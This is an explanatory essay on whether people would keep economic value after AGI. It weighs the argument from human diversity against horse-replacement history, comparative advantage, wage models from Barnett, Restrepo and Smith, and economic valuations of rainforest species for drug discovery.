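# Whether humans keep economic value after AGI, and the argument from human diversity

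## The question and the argument from human diversity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all work, mental and physical, at least as well as people can. Economists, AI researchers and writers on technology disagree about how AGI would affect human earnings, and in particular about whether anyone would still pay for human work once machines could do it for less. According to the diversity argument, people would keep some economic value because they differ from machines and from one another, and because a varied population finds things that a uniform one misses.

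As of December 2026, AI is a good part of the way to AGI. The strongest models work as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Their results on ordinary professional work are less consistent. Automating physical work depends on robots, which spread more slowly than software because factories and spare parts take time, as Emad Mostaque, founder of the AI company Stability AI, pointed out in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Machines Are Taking Our Jobs*.

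### Value, price and upkeep

The definition of AGI covers what machines can do but not what they cost. In *What Will Remain for People to Do*, the economist Daniel Susskind uses a stricter definition, on which machines perform every economically useful task more productively than people, but even this doesn't determine who gets the work. In his example, robots exist that fold laundry more productively than a person does, but a human cleaner costs so much less that it makes sense to use the cleaner. Human earnings are therefore most at risk if machines are both as good as people and cheaper, so the diversity argument has to hold in that case.

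The economic value of a person's work is what someone would pay to have it rather than go without it, which depends on what else is available. Suppose a software firm's only tester has found 60 faults in a program, each worth $100 to the firm, and the firm is considering two candidates for a second tester. The first candidate thinks much like the current tester and finds 40 faults, but 35 are already on the list, so this candidate adds 5 faults, worth $500. The second finds only 30 faults, but 25 are new, worth $2,500. Economists call the value of one more unit, given the units already there, its marginal value. The second candidate's marginal value is five times the first's despite finding fewer faults, and the appeal of the diversity argument comes from cases like this one.

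If a program can find the same 25 faults for $50, the firm has no reason to pay a person more than that, even though fixing the faults is worth as much to the firm as before. A substitute, meaning another way to get the same result, limits the price of the original however useful the original is. This limit is separate from the worker's subsistence cost, which is the amount needed to keep a person alive and able to work. If the testing takes a week and a week's food and rent come to $400, the tester's work still has positive economic value, but the tester cannot live on $50. Susskind likewise distinguishes the claim that tasks will remain for people from the claim that those tasks will pay enough to live on.

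Economic value does not measure a person's moral worth. A small child earns nothing, and nobody thinks the child's life matters less for it. In *When AI Can Do the Work, What's Left of Human Value?*, Xu argues that stronger machines threaten human value as such only if value means productive advantage in the labour market, and that people are also parents, citizens and moral agents. People could therefore earn nothing after AGI and matter just as much, so an appeal to human dignity does not show that anyone will pay them a wage.

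### The argument in steps

The diversity argument has no canonical statement. Its steps, put in order, come to something like this:

1. Discovery is a search among possibilities that nobody has yet examined.
2. Searchers who differ from one another find things that similar searchers miss.
3. Human minds vary in ways that machines will not match.
4. Variety, once lost, is hard to recover.
5. So it pays to keep people, and to keep them varied.

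Treating discovery as search is mostly a choice of model, and no experiment could refute it. But how much of value remains to be found is an empirical question. If little remained, searchers of any kind would be of little use.

Different searchers cover more ground almost by definition, since two testers who find the same faults find no more than one would alone. How much more they cover is an empirical question, and it depends on their competence as well as their differences. A tester who reports lines of code at random is very different from the others but doesn't help. Someone also has to separate the good finds from the bad, which costs money.

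The argument depends mostly on the claim that machines will not match human variety, which is a wholly empirical forecast. Engineers could build variety into machines on purpose. Edge's *Another Kind Of Diversity* proposes that they should, by putting some AIs in places such as the surface of the moon or the bottom of deep ocean trenches and leaving them to educate themselves without human contact. An AI that taught itself on the moon might differ from other minds more than any two people differ from each other. The argument therefore requires that people differ in particular ways that machines do not cover, and that those differences lead to discoveries someone wants, rather than just that people are more varied than machines.

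Whether lost variety is hard to recover is also an empirical question, and the answer probably differs from case to case. When a species dies out, its genes are lost unless someone has stored them. A craft can vanish in a generation if people learn it only by practice and nobody writes the method down. Difficulty of recovery creates option value, the value of keeping something now because it may prove useful later. Option value can justify supporting a person whose work has no use this year, but only if the chance of needing that person later, and the harm of going without them, outweigh the cost of support.

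Even if all of this is true, keeping people makes economic sense only if the variety each additional person contributes is worth more than that person's subsistence cost, and if the gain goes to whoever pays that cost. The variety of eight billion people may be worth an enormous sum in total while the last person added contributes almost nothing, and a buyer who wanted only the variety might be content with far fewer people.

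The usual analogy is with a rainforest, where clearing the land for timber could destroy undiscovered drugs worth more than the timber. Economists have tried to price that chance for individual species. The cheap-substitute objection is that a buyer of variety will choose the cheapest source. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more able than any person, could design AI minds that are more diverse than people and use much less energy.

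### Who argues something like this

Letzing (2025) gives the plainest version of the argument from human diversity in *Too offbeat to automate?*, written for the World Economic Forum. Letzing argues that economic growth still relies on people for big ideas, and that efforts to automate the output of history's most unconventional thinkers may only expose the limits of chips, data and algorithms. This claim concerns an economy in which AI falls well short of AGI. It doesn't address what happens to the price of human ideas when machines can produce equally good ones.

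Mostaque's book *The Last Economy* contains a formula that a defender of the diversity argument might well borrow. Its eighth chapter, *The MIND of a Civilization*, divides a society's wealth into four kinds of capital. Material capital is matter and energy in useful arrangements, and intelligence capital is the accumulated ability to solve problems. Network capital consists of trust, relationships and channels of communication. Diversity capital is the variety of approaches, perspectives and possibilities that a system maintains, which Mostaque describes as insurance against uncertainty. The book multiplies the four:

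M × I × N × D = Civilizational Vitality

Because the terms are multiplied, a zero in any one of them makes the product zero. Mostaque's example of failure is the Soviet Union, which had plenty of material and intelligence capital, but mistrust ruined its networks and central planning eliminated its diversity. His example of success is the Inca, who grew three thousand varieties of potato, so when one failed, others survived.

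Because the terms are multiplied, one more unit of diversity raises the product by M × I × N. If machines made intelligence capital a hundred times larger, each unit of diversity would add a hundred times as much. But D can come from crops, institutions or different designs of machine as well as from human minds, and the formula treats all these sources alike. Vitality also isn't a price, so a society can depend on its variety without anyone in it earning a wage for being different.

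Mostaque does not conclude that people keep their economic value. The book's introduction, *The Thousand-Day Window*, predicts that in the long run people will be alive but "economically irrelevant", unless they build an economy in which relevance is not economic. The first chapter, *The Intelligence Inversion*, puts the economic value of a human at less than zero for a growing majority of cognitive tasks. It mainly compares costs. An employer pays for a knowledge worker's salary, office, training and sick days, but only for usage fees and electricity with an AI. By the chapter's figures, a typical American writer earned about $35 an hour in early 2023, while a 750-word draft from OpenAI's model GPT-4 cost about six cents. Mostaque calls the underlying difference the "Metabolic Rift", because people need food, shelter and rest while machines need only power.

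Those figures show that hiring the person is a bad bargain, but not that the person's work has negative value, meaning that a buyer would pay to be rid of it. Mostaque gave a reason for this stronger claim in a podcast interview, The Singju Post's *Why GDP & Capitalism Is Obsolete in an AI World* (2025). He argued that a person on a team of AIs is its weakest member, and that a team with such a member loses to a team without one. According to the diversity argument, however, a weaker colleague can improve a team by making different mistakes. Which view is right in a given job depends on how much the person's mistakes overlap with the machines', and on whether the team can ignore the person's bad advice while keeping the good.

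More recent papers focus on providing for people rather than on how people earn. *Common Wealth* (Mostaque, 2026) describes an economy whose problem is "how to provision members who need not produce", and treats personhood as a status that does not depend on capability. Mostaque does not argue from the four capitals to a wage for varied people, so anyone who wants to draw that conclusion has to supply the argument.

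Another argument is based on the cost of searching, rather than the value of what people find. The world is full of small niches, such as a job that exists in only one town, or a problem that calls for some plumbing, some programming and a knowledge of one particular family. People spread into these niches by trying out combinations of middling skills, and together they carry out a vast search without a planner. A central AI that tried to model and fill every niche would have to pay for all the information and computing, and might do better to leave the exploring to people. This argument also uses the example of a rainforest, but as a bad place to run robots rather than as a source of undiscovered drugs. Heat, damp and insects wear out machines that need cooling, sealed casings and a steady power supply, whereas people heal, adapt and eat what grows nearby.

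How much this argument proves depends on prices, and it includes none. It also compares people with a single central planner, though they are more likely to compete with many cheap machine agents, each searching its own niche. In *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, Mostaque told the podcast host Shapira that a company would soon be able to make a digital double of an office worker that cost perhaps ten dollars a month to run. If that is even roughly right, people would be cheaper than machines mainly for physical work in rough surroundings. Even the best person available in a tiny niche may also earn too little to pay rent.

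In *Do Androids Dream of Endangered Sheep?*, a 2018 Legal Planet essay, the legal scholar Dan Farber speculates about why AIs might value ecosystems. Farber argues that things gain value as their owners get better at using them. Oil, for example, became far more valuable once people could use it to run engines as well as to make kerosene for lamps. By analogy, data become more valuable as their holder gets smarter, and an ecosystem contains a lot of data: the DNA, the way DNA forms organisms, and all the interactions among them. AIs much smarter than people might therefore prize a jungle or a coral reef as a database and, even with no immediate use for it, preserve it for its option value, in case it became useful later.

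Farber's essay is about living species and makes no such case for human workers. Someone could extend the argument to people, since a human population also holds a great deal of information. That would give an AI a reason to keep people for study, but studying them requires no job or wage, and the reason would weaken as the AI finished copying the data it wanted.

### Who would pay

Economic value requires a buyer, and the possible buyers of human variety want different things from it. Firms want the discoveries it leads to. The software firm in the example wants the 25 new faults and does not care whether a person or a program found them, so a cheap substitute reduces human earnings most when the buyers are firms. Firms may still pay people for other services. The working paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, as reported by MIT Sloan (2026), predicts that the ability to verify what AI agents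 produce will become a critical source of value for companies. Companies would be paying for checking rather than for variety, but variety can still matter because a checker who makes the same mistakes as the machine is little use.

Susskind gives three reasons why tasks could remain for people after AGI. Comparative advantage can leave people some work even when machines are better at everything, some people believe that a human ought to make certain moral decisions, and customers sometimes want a person because it is a person. He does not list finding what machines miss. Economists sometimes use the term "relational goods" for goods that buyers value partly because a human provides them. A cheaper machine version does not replace these goods for a buyer who cares about the difference. But customers still need money to buy them, and if they have lost their wages too, it has to come from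 savings, from shares in the machines or from the state.

An AI system acting for itself would be a new kind of buyer. Grinnell College's *Humans, AI, and the Long Horizon* predicts that an advanced AI will see people as a resource and maintain their diversity, culture and cognitive richness. Whether it would do so depends on its aims, its power and, as critics of such proposals reply, whether it could get the same variety elsewhere. An AI that controlled enough land and energy could keep people fed and housed without hiring them. Those people would have economic value in the strict sense, since the AI would give up resources to support them rather than go without them, but they would have no income of their own and nothing to bargain with.

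## Working horses: comparative advantage and the cost of upkeep

Any premium that people earn for their variety after AGI will add to what they earn from ordinary work. If the ordinary wage is close to nothing, they will have to live on the premium alone. People who disagree about the ordinary wage often argue about horses, because within about forty years engines took over most of the work that horses did.

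### From 26 million animals to 3 million

The number of horses and mules in the United States peaked at 26,493,000 in 1915, according to the five-yearly figures in Kilby (2007), *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*. It fell to 18.9 million by 1930, 11.6 million by 1945 and 3,089,000 by 1960, 88 percent below the peak.

Farmers replaced horses with tractors because tractors did the work faster and for less money, though horses were no weaker than before. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) cites a 1943 study in the South in which tractors cut the per-acre operating expenses of certain jobs by up to half compared with mules.

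Upkeep made matters worse, because a horse eats every day whether or not it works, while a parked tractor burns no fuel. By 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still worked their horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year. If an animal costs $100 a year to keep, upkeep comes to $1 per working day when it works a hundred days a year, but $10 when it works only ten. As work declined, more owners sold their animals for slaughter. About 6 percent of the horses and mules that left farms in 1940 became animal food, and by 1956 the share was about 49 percent.

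Horses stayed in use on some farms where a tractor made no economic sense. In the Southeast, labour was cheap, and a farmer with a few acres of cotton or tobacco usually couldn't afford a tractor and its implements. In 1956, horse-drawn machines still planted about 12 percent of the acreage that corn and cotton planters covered. But the average horse-drawn planter covered 16 acres a year, compared with 70 for a tractor-drawn one, and Csorba expected this work to shrink further as small farms merged.

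Horse numbers later recovered, mostly because people wanted to ride. Kilby reports an industry estimate of 9.2 million horses in 2003, a minority of which worked for police forces, carriage operators and ranches. Counts limited to farms are much lower. The US Department of Agriculture reported 3,621,348 horses and ponies for 2012. Riders want a horse, not just transport, and some customers will similarly want a performance to be given by a human.

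These figures give the number of animals rather than prices, but they show roughly how many horses were worth their upkeep to somebody. They are evidence about when work stops paying for upkeep, but they don't forecast the human population, since people can live without a wage.

### Comparative advantage by example

Unlike horses, people can trade, and the main reason to expect them to keep working is comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a product if it gives up less of other products to make it than other producers do. Even someone who is worse at making everything has a comparative advantage in something. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 units of product A or 10 units of product B, and a person can make 1 unit of either. The AI gives up 10 units of A for each unit of B, while the person gives up only 1, so the person should make B. If ten people spend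 an hour on B while the AI makes A, they produce 100 A and 10 B in total. If they swap jobs, they produce 10 A and 10 B.

The person's wage depends on the price of an hour of the AI's time. A buyer who wants one unit of B can get it from a person in an hour or from the AI in six minutes, so nobody will pay the person more than a tenth of the price of an AI-hour. If an AI-hour costs $1, the person earns at most $0.10 an hour. If it costs $1,000, the person can earn up to $100 an hour without being any more productive. The software tester in the earlier example needed $400 a week to live, or $10 an hour for a forty-hour week. At this ratio, the tester would earn that only if an AI-hour cost at least $100. The wage could fall below a tenth of the price of an AI-hour if so many people made B that they pushed its price down.

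The theorem guarantees that both sides can gain from some trade, but the weaker side's share may be too small to live on. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that the principle doesn't determine wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains. Horses also had a comparative advantage, in pulling things, but it didn't cover the cost of their feed.

### The price of an AI-hour

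The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that AI's time could stay expensive because AI runs on computing power, which is limited at any moment and which people don't need in order to work. In Smith's example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times as productive as the human doctor, but using it as a doctor gives up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine. So the human sees the patient and can earn up to $200 for the hour.

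Smith thinks this argument would still hold if computing power grew, because a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for AI. But the price of computing power depends on the value of the last unit, which can fall even as the total value rises. The economist Phil Trammell told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, can be read as the value of a computation halving every eighteen months. Patel replied that an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, costs more to rent in 2026 than it did three years earlier, because better models have made each hour of its use more valuable. Recent rental prices therefore fit Smith's argument, though the longer history of computing does not.

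Smith also explains why comparative advantage failed to save the horses. They took up city land and their keepers' time, and once motor vehicles appeared, owners could use both more profitably. For people, the equivalent resource could be energy. If AI's owners could turn any amount of energy into computing power, they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith considers this unlikely, partly because the high cost of chip factories also limits computing power, and partly because governments would probably intervene. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he had called well-paid human work possible rather than certain, and he recommended legal limits on data centres' use of energy and land.

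In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, a March 2024 email exchange, the technology writer Steve Newman asked why an owner who cared only about wealth would feed and house workers at all. The same land, materials and electricity could go into more chip factories, so a shortage of computing power is itself a reason to build more of it. Smith answered that this depends on the technology. The two agreed that people would have plenty of work if something natural limited the number of AIs, though Newman did not expect a serious natural limit, or if governments limited it, for instance by restricting data centres' energy use. Without either limit, people would need a share of the wealth from some other source. Smith added that none of this would be necessary while some skills remained exclusively human.

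The ease of copying AI supports Newman. A new human worker takes about twenty years to raise and educate, whereas a new copy of an AI can start within minutes on any free hardware. If an hour of AI work sells for $1,000 and costs $1 to provide, the AI's owners will want to keep building hardware until the price falls. Chip factories take years to build, so the price, and human wages with it, could stay high for some time. But the usual examples of comparative advantage hold the number of workers fixed, which is a poor assumption about AI over several decades.

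### Why people might do better than horses

Some economists reply that people differ from horses in ways that should protect their wages. Engines outperformed horses by a similar factor at almost every job, so horses had no better job to move to. AI's advantages are more uneven. An AI that could do the work of a thousand programmers but only two economists would be an imperfect substitute for people, because the number of people it could replace would vary by task. People could then specialise where AI's advantage is smallest, which would free AI for work where its advantage is larger.

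The better a person is at a job relative to the AI, the more they can earn as a fraction of the AI's price. A person who is half as good as the AI at economics can earn up to half the price of an AI-hour, which is only $0.50 if an AI-hour costs $1. Horses, too, could do things engines couldn't, such as find their own food and their own way home. Engines could still replace them without being better by the same factor at everything, as long as they were the cheaper way to do each job.

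Unlike horses, people can also operate tools such as tractors. Farmers still earn a living even though food has become much cheaper, because tractors let each of them produce far more. But investors can put money into either tools for people or machines that need no people. Suppose that people with tools produce H × L^(2/3) × K^(1/3), where L is labour, K is the capital they use and H is the quality of their technology. Fully automatic machines produce M for each unit of capital. Investors will move capital between the two until one more unit earns the same in either, which makes the wage proportional to H^1.5 ÷ M^0.5. If automatic machines improve by 12 percent a year, technology for people has to improve by about 4 percent a year to keep wages level. If it improves by only 2 percent, wages fall by about 3 percent a year.

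Finally, people own the machines, whereas horses owned nothing. Owners will have more to spend and may spend some of it on things other people make. But ownership supports wages only if owners choose human work over a cheaper machine version, and people who own no machines get no direct income from them.

### Land and the floor under wages

In an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett argues that wages could rise for years after AGI and still end up below subsistence. He uses a standard formula for a country's output:

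Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

In the formula Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, Y is output, A is technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents are positive and add to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b × W^c. AGI counts as labour because it can replace a worker in any task. Companies can add AGI and capital but not land. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of s, the wage is multiplied by s^(−c).

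If c is 0.1, for example, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital halves the wage. Technology that doubled A would restore it, and Barnett thinks faster innovation could well outweigh scarcity for many years. He doesn't expect this to last, because technology has physical limits. Growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, each further increase in the number of AIs lowers the wage.

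Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and the survivors could earn more as labour became scarcer. After AGI, the lower limit on wages is the cost of running an AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. If so, AIs would keep working at wages that people couldn't live on, and a shortage of human workers would no longer push wages back up. Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years. These probabilities don't come from the formula. He isn't forecasting starvation, since people could live on dividends, welfare or charity.

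### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives a more hopeful answer. In the model, the amount of each kind of work is L + Q/α, where L is human labour, Q is computing power and α is the amount of computing power that replaces one unit of human labour. The main assumptions are that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, so machines can do any of it with enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit.

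Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as arts and crafts or hospitality, which doesn't. In the long run machines do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside them. If people alone made some essential product, its supply would stay roughly fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and its price would rise until machines started making it too. In the earlier example, the AIs would end up making B as well as A, and a person's wage would settle at exactly a tenth of the price of an AI-hour.

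The cost of the computing power that could replace a person's work therefore limits their wage. Suppose an hour of bookkeeping takes 50 units of computing power, each of which could produce $0.20 of output elsewhere. A human bookkeeper saves the economy $10 an hour and earns $10. People whose work is supplementary and not automated earn less than this limit, because otherwise automating their work would be profitable.

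Wages in the model don't fall to zero, even with unlimited computing power, because the value of each unit of computing power settles at a positive level. Twice as much computing power can do twice as much of everything, so the last unit stays as useful as the one before. But wages stop growing while output keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo illustrates this with estimates in flops, or calculations per second. A human brain may perform 10^16 to 10^18 flops, so eight billion brains perform at most about 10^28. Total computing power could eventually reach 10^54 flops, in which case labour's share would be less than one part in 10^26.

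Restrepo nevertheless concludes that total wages will be higher than they were before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. If they could earn more there, moving them would raise total output, but a competitive economy already allocates workers so that output is as high as possible. So their wages in the AGI economy must be at least as high as they were before AGI. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone needs land or another scarce resource, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for that resource. Horses were in a similar position, since they needed stables and people to look after them.

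The disagreement with Barnett is therefore mostly about whether anything besides labour and computing power stays scarce. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that output can keep growing in proportion to labour and computing power alone, since materials such as rare earth minerals may run short. They also point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation. Workers today already benefit from partial automation, so they could lose from the remaining automation and still be better off than workers in an economy without machines.

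Wages may also collapse as the economy approaches full automation. This happens in the most aggressive scenario in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), in which machines can do every task within five years. Wages can recover once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again, but a fixed supply of minerals or other resources can stop the recovery.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) calculates that, under a formula like Barnett's, if machines never learned to do one essential physical task, workers would instead keep a fixed share of income equal to the exponent on physical work. If that exponent were 0.2, they would receive a fifth of all income as the economy kept growing. But an economy in which machines couldn't do such a task would not have reached AGI in the strict sense.

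### Which people firms would still pay for

These models mostly treat workers as amounts of labour, but *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models firms whose members have different skills. Its example has six coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers with the reverse scores, and two coordinators, who score 1 at both but help other people work together. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding score and average writing score, which is low if either average is low. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5.

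Before AI arrives, coders and writers earn 4.15 each and coordinators 2.41, in units where running one copy of an AI costs 1. An AI that matches the average person working alone leaves everyone employed, because mixed human teams still outperform it. But its copies increase output and lower prices, so coders and writers earn 2.90 and coordinators 1.30. If the AI then surpasses every person at coding and writing but gets no better at coordination, coders and writers earn 0.39 and coordinators 0.48. Coordinators then earn more than coders and writers because they raise the output of very capable AIs.

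As in the diversity argument, the coders and writers earn more because they differ from each other. However, the model has only one type of AI. If firms could rent one AI with a coder's skills and another with a writer's, each for 1, a human coder would be worth no more than the matching AI. The premium for mixed skills would disappear, because machines could supply the same mixture.

The model also gives a formula for what a firm that uses AI will bid for one more person. The bid equals the rent of the AI copies that the firm could do without if it hired the person and kept output the same:

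bid = rent of one AI copy + sum over all skills of [value of one point of the skill × (person's score − AI's score)]

Suppose an AI copy costs $1 an hour, a point of coding is worth $0.10 and a point of coordination is worth $0.80. Someone who is 5 points worse than the AI at coding but 2 points better at coordination is worth $1 − $0.50 + $1.60, or $2.10 an hour. A person can therefore be worth more than an AI that is far better at most tasks, if the person is better at something the firm values highly. Coordination is plausibly such a skill for now. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate by OpenAI's Noam Brown that less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs in frontier AI came from coordination among agents.

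Wages can fall a long way in this model without anyone losing a job, because people's alternative to employment is worth only 0.25, so they will accept very low pay. When Imas and colleagues raise the alternative to 1, the same as the cost of an AI copy, jobs can vanish suddenly. In one case, all twelve coders and writers have work until AI coordination reaches a certain level. Firms made up entirely of AIs then become cheaper than human firms, and all twelve lose their jobs. A high cost of living would have the same effect as a good alternative, since people can't accept a wage that doesn't keep them alive.

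### When a person's contribution is negative

The bid can also be negative. If the person in the example were 5 points worse at coding and 1 point worse at coordination, the bid would be $1 − $0.50 − $0.80, or −$0.30. The firm would be better off without this person even if they worked for free.

This can happen when a slow worker holds up fast machines. Suppose fifty AI agents, each costing $2 an hour, have to stop whenever a person reviews a decision. A six-minute review costs the firm $10 in idle agent time. If the average review improves the result by $8, the firm loses an average of $2 per review, before paying the reviewer. The loss would be smaller if the agents could do something else while they waited, and larger if there were more agents.

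In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, his original reply to Smith, Newman gives other reasons. Explaining a job to a person may take longer than having an AI do it, and jobs may change faster than people can learn them. A less reliable worker can also waste valuable materials. Suppose each machine part uses $200 of metal, and an AI spoils one part in a hundred while a person spoils four. On average, the person wastes $6 more metal per part. If the AI's labour costs $5 per part, the factory saves money by using the AI even if the person works for free.

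A lower price can make up for worse work only until the losses from that work exceed the cost of AI labour. Beyond that point, the worker would have to pay the employer for the job. Comparative advantage doesn't rule this out, because the simple version of the theorem ignores the cost of combining one producer's work with another's.

Mostaque's claim that adding a human to a team of AIs makes it worse is therefore true of some teams. Human work can still have value elsewhere, because people can work separately from the machines, as horses continued to do on small farms. In *Organizing Intelligence*, all-human teams survive in some small markets even when AI firms dominate the large ones.

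### Horses and new ideas

Horse breeds differed in size, speed and temperament, but a farmer who bought another workhorse wanted more pulling power, and a tractor supplied it. The fall from 26 million animals to 3 million shows what can happen to an expensive source of a standard service when a cheaper one appears. Because nobody kept horses for their variety of ideas, the decline doesn't test whether a varied population keeps its value by finding new things.

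Restrepo's model leaves out this kind of variety as well. It treats a unit of a given kind of work, including science, as the same whoever does it, so scientists are worth the computing power needed to replace them. In the model's terms, a defender of the diversity argument has to claim that for some discoveries α is enormous, because machines would need vast computing power to make them without people, or infinite, because machines could not make them at all. Even if that is true, only the people likely to make those discoveries would earn the premium, and everyone else would earn the ordinary wage.

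## Drug discovery in rainforests: what one more species is worth

Drug companies have paid for samples of wild plants and microbes because one species may contain a useful chemical that the others lack. Farmers did not buy workhorses for their differences, so drug discovery is a closer test of the diversity argument than the horse market. Economists have worked out in some detail what one more species adds to a search.

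### Medicines from wild plants

The Madagascar periwinkle, a small flowering plant, contains vincristine and vinblastine, which doctors use against leukaemia and other cancers. Taxol, another cancer drug, first came from the Pacific yew tree. Plants make such chemicals largely because they can't run away. Rausser and Small (2000) point out in *Valuing Research Leads* that these chemical defences are especially well developed in deserts, rainforests and coral reefs, where the pressures on living things are severe.

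In 1997, nearly a quarter of prescription medicines in the United States contained active ingredients from plants, the economist David Simpson noted in *Biodiversity Prospecting* (Resources for the Future). Such figures encouraged conservationists to hope that bioprospecting, the search for valuable chemicals and genes in wild organisms, would pay for protecting the forests. Tropical countries would charge drug companies for access, and the income would make a standing forest worth more than a cleared one. Simpson recalled in *The Price of Biodiversity* (Issues in Science and Technology) that some conservationists and governments had projected revenues of hundreds of billions of dollars.

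In the best-known contract, from 1991, the American drug company Merck agreed to give Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute (INBio) a two-year research budget of about $1.1 million and a royalty on any resulting drug. In return, INBio would supply extracts of wild plants, insects and microbes. INBio also promised a tenth of the budget and half of any royalties to Costa Rica's national parks.

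The contract produced little for either side. Costello and Ward (2007), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, report that Merck invested less than $5 million and that no major discovery benefited both the company and the forest. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, most of the payments covered INBio's costs of processing samples. Such payments give nobody a reason to protect another hectare. Costa Rica's first commercial success came only in 2005, from a different partner, the biotechnology company Diversa, which developed an enzyme for manufacturing cotton and a fluorescent protein used as a chemical marker.

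Even a successful drug discovery may do little for the forest it came from. Chemists discovered taxol in an American yew, but by 2000 the drug's main source was the Himalayan yew. Once a company knows which chemical it wants, it can buy from the cheapest supplier and no longer needs the forest where the chemical was found.

### The value of one more species

Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, asked what a drug company would pay for one more species, given all the species it could already test. In their model, testing a species costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p. A success earns the company R dollars after the cost of clinical trials. The company tests one species after another until it succeeds. A second success is worth nothing because the drug has already been discovered.

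Suppose the company already has n species. An extra one matters only if all n fail. Each fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, assuming that one result tells the company nothing about the next. The company then tests the extra species, paying c for a chance p of gaining R. On average it gains pR − c. Multiplying this gain by the chance of needing the species gives:

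value of one more species = (pR − c) × (1 − p)^n

Suppose p is one in a million, R is $1 billion and c is $100. If the company has no other species to test, one is worth $1,000 − $100, or $900. If it already has 10 million others, the chance that all of them fail is about 1 in 22,000, so one more species is worth about 4 cents. The 10 million species together are worth about $900 million to the company. A forest can therefore be very valuable as a whole even though a company would pay almost nothing to save a small part of it.

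A higher p doesn't solve the problem. Caffeine occurs in both coffee and tea, so someone who has coffee doesn't need tea as a stimulant. The extra species adds little value if useful chemicals are common, because the company will probably find one before reaching it, or if they are rare, because it probably doesn't contain one. Its value is highest when p is roughly 1/n + c/R, but is still small.

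Simpson and colleagues wanted an upper bound, so they picked the p that gave the highest value. They assumed 250,000 plant species, an R of $450 million and a c of $3,600, which makes that p 12 in a million. A test then gains $1,800 on average, and there is about a 5 percent chance that all the other species fail, so one more species adds about $90 to a search. If p were twice as high, it would add only about $18, because the search would almost certainly have ended already. If p were a third lower, the average gain would just cover the cost of the test, and the species would add nothing.

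A species can be useful in more than one search. Simpson and colleagues assumed about 10.5 searches a year, forever, and discounted future money at 10 percent a year. This multiplies the value of one more species by about 105, to roughly $9,400. Their result is very sensitive to the number of species. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment's *Ecosystems and Human Well-being* puts the number on Earth, including animals and microbes, at 5 to 30 million. With 5 million candidates and the same R and c, no value of p makes one more species worth even a cent.

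Landowners make decisions by the hectare, so we need to know how many species each hectare saves. Ecologists have found that the number of species in a region grows more slowly than its area, roughly in proportion to area^z. Simpson and colleagues set z at 0.25, so doubling the area adds only about 19 percent more species. In western Ecuador, the richest region in their data, each thousand hectares held almost nine plant species that grow nowhere else. One more hectare there conserves about 0.002 of a species, which is worth about $21. This is a one-time payment for permanent protection, and a farmer can usually earn far more by clearing the land.

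The calculation counts only the company's profits, but patients also gain from a new drug. Simpson and Craft (1996), in *The Social Value of Using Biodiversity in New Pharmaceutical Product Research*, added the gains to consumers and still found values small compared with those of other uses of the land.

Some conservation donors hoped that investing in prospecting would raise the value of species. Simpson and Sedjo (1996), in *Investments in Biodiversity Prospecting and Incentives for Conservation*, modeled a company that could pay for faster tests and so reach the last species sooner. They concluded that if one more species were worth much, companies would already have bought the equipment to reach it. More investment might produce more drugs, but it would barely change what anyone would pay for an extra species.

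### Searching with prior knowledge

The 1996 model assumes that companies test species in no particular order. Rausser and Small objected that hardly anyone searches that way. A chemist looking for a pesticide might start with a fern that thrives among swarms of insects, since it has presumably evolved a defence. After screening the venom of only 70 species of snake, one company found an anticoagulant that went into human trials. In the 1990s the US National Park Service was granting about 25 permits a year to collect samples at Yellowstone, where an organism from the hot springs had already led to a valuable method of copying DNA. Rausser and Small compared this with drilling for oil, where a site next to a known field costs more than a random patch of ground.

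Rausser and Small therefore gave each candidate its own chance of success and had the company test the most promising first. A promising candidate is valuable partly because it makes a discovery more likely, and partly because an early success saves the cost of all the later tests. They call this additional value the candidate's information rent. They calculated that a hectare in western Ecuador was worth $9,177 instead of $21, which could be enough to affect what people do with the land.

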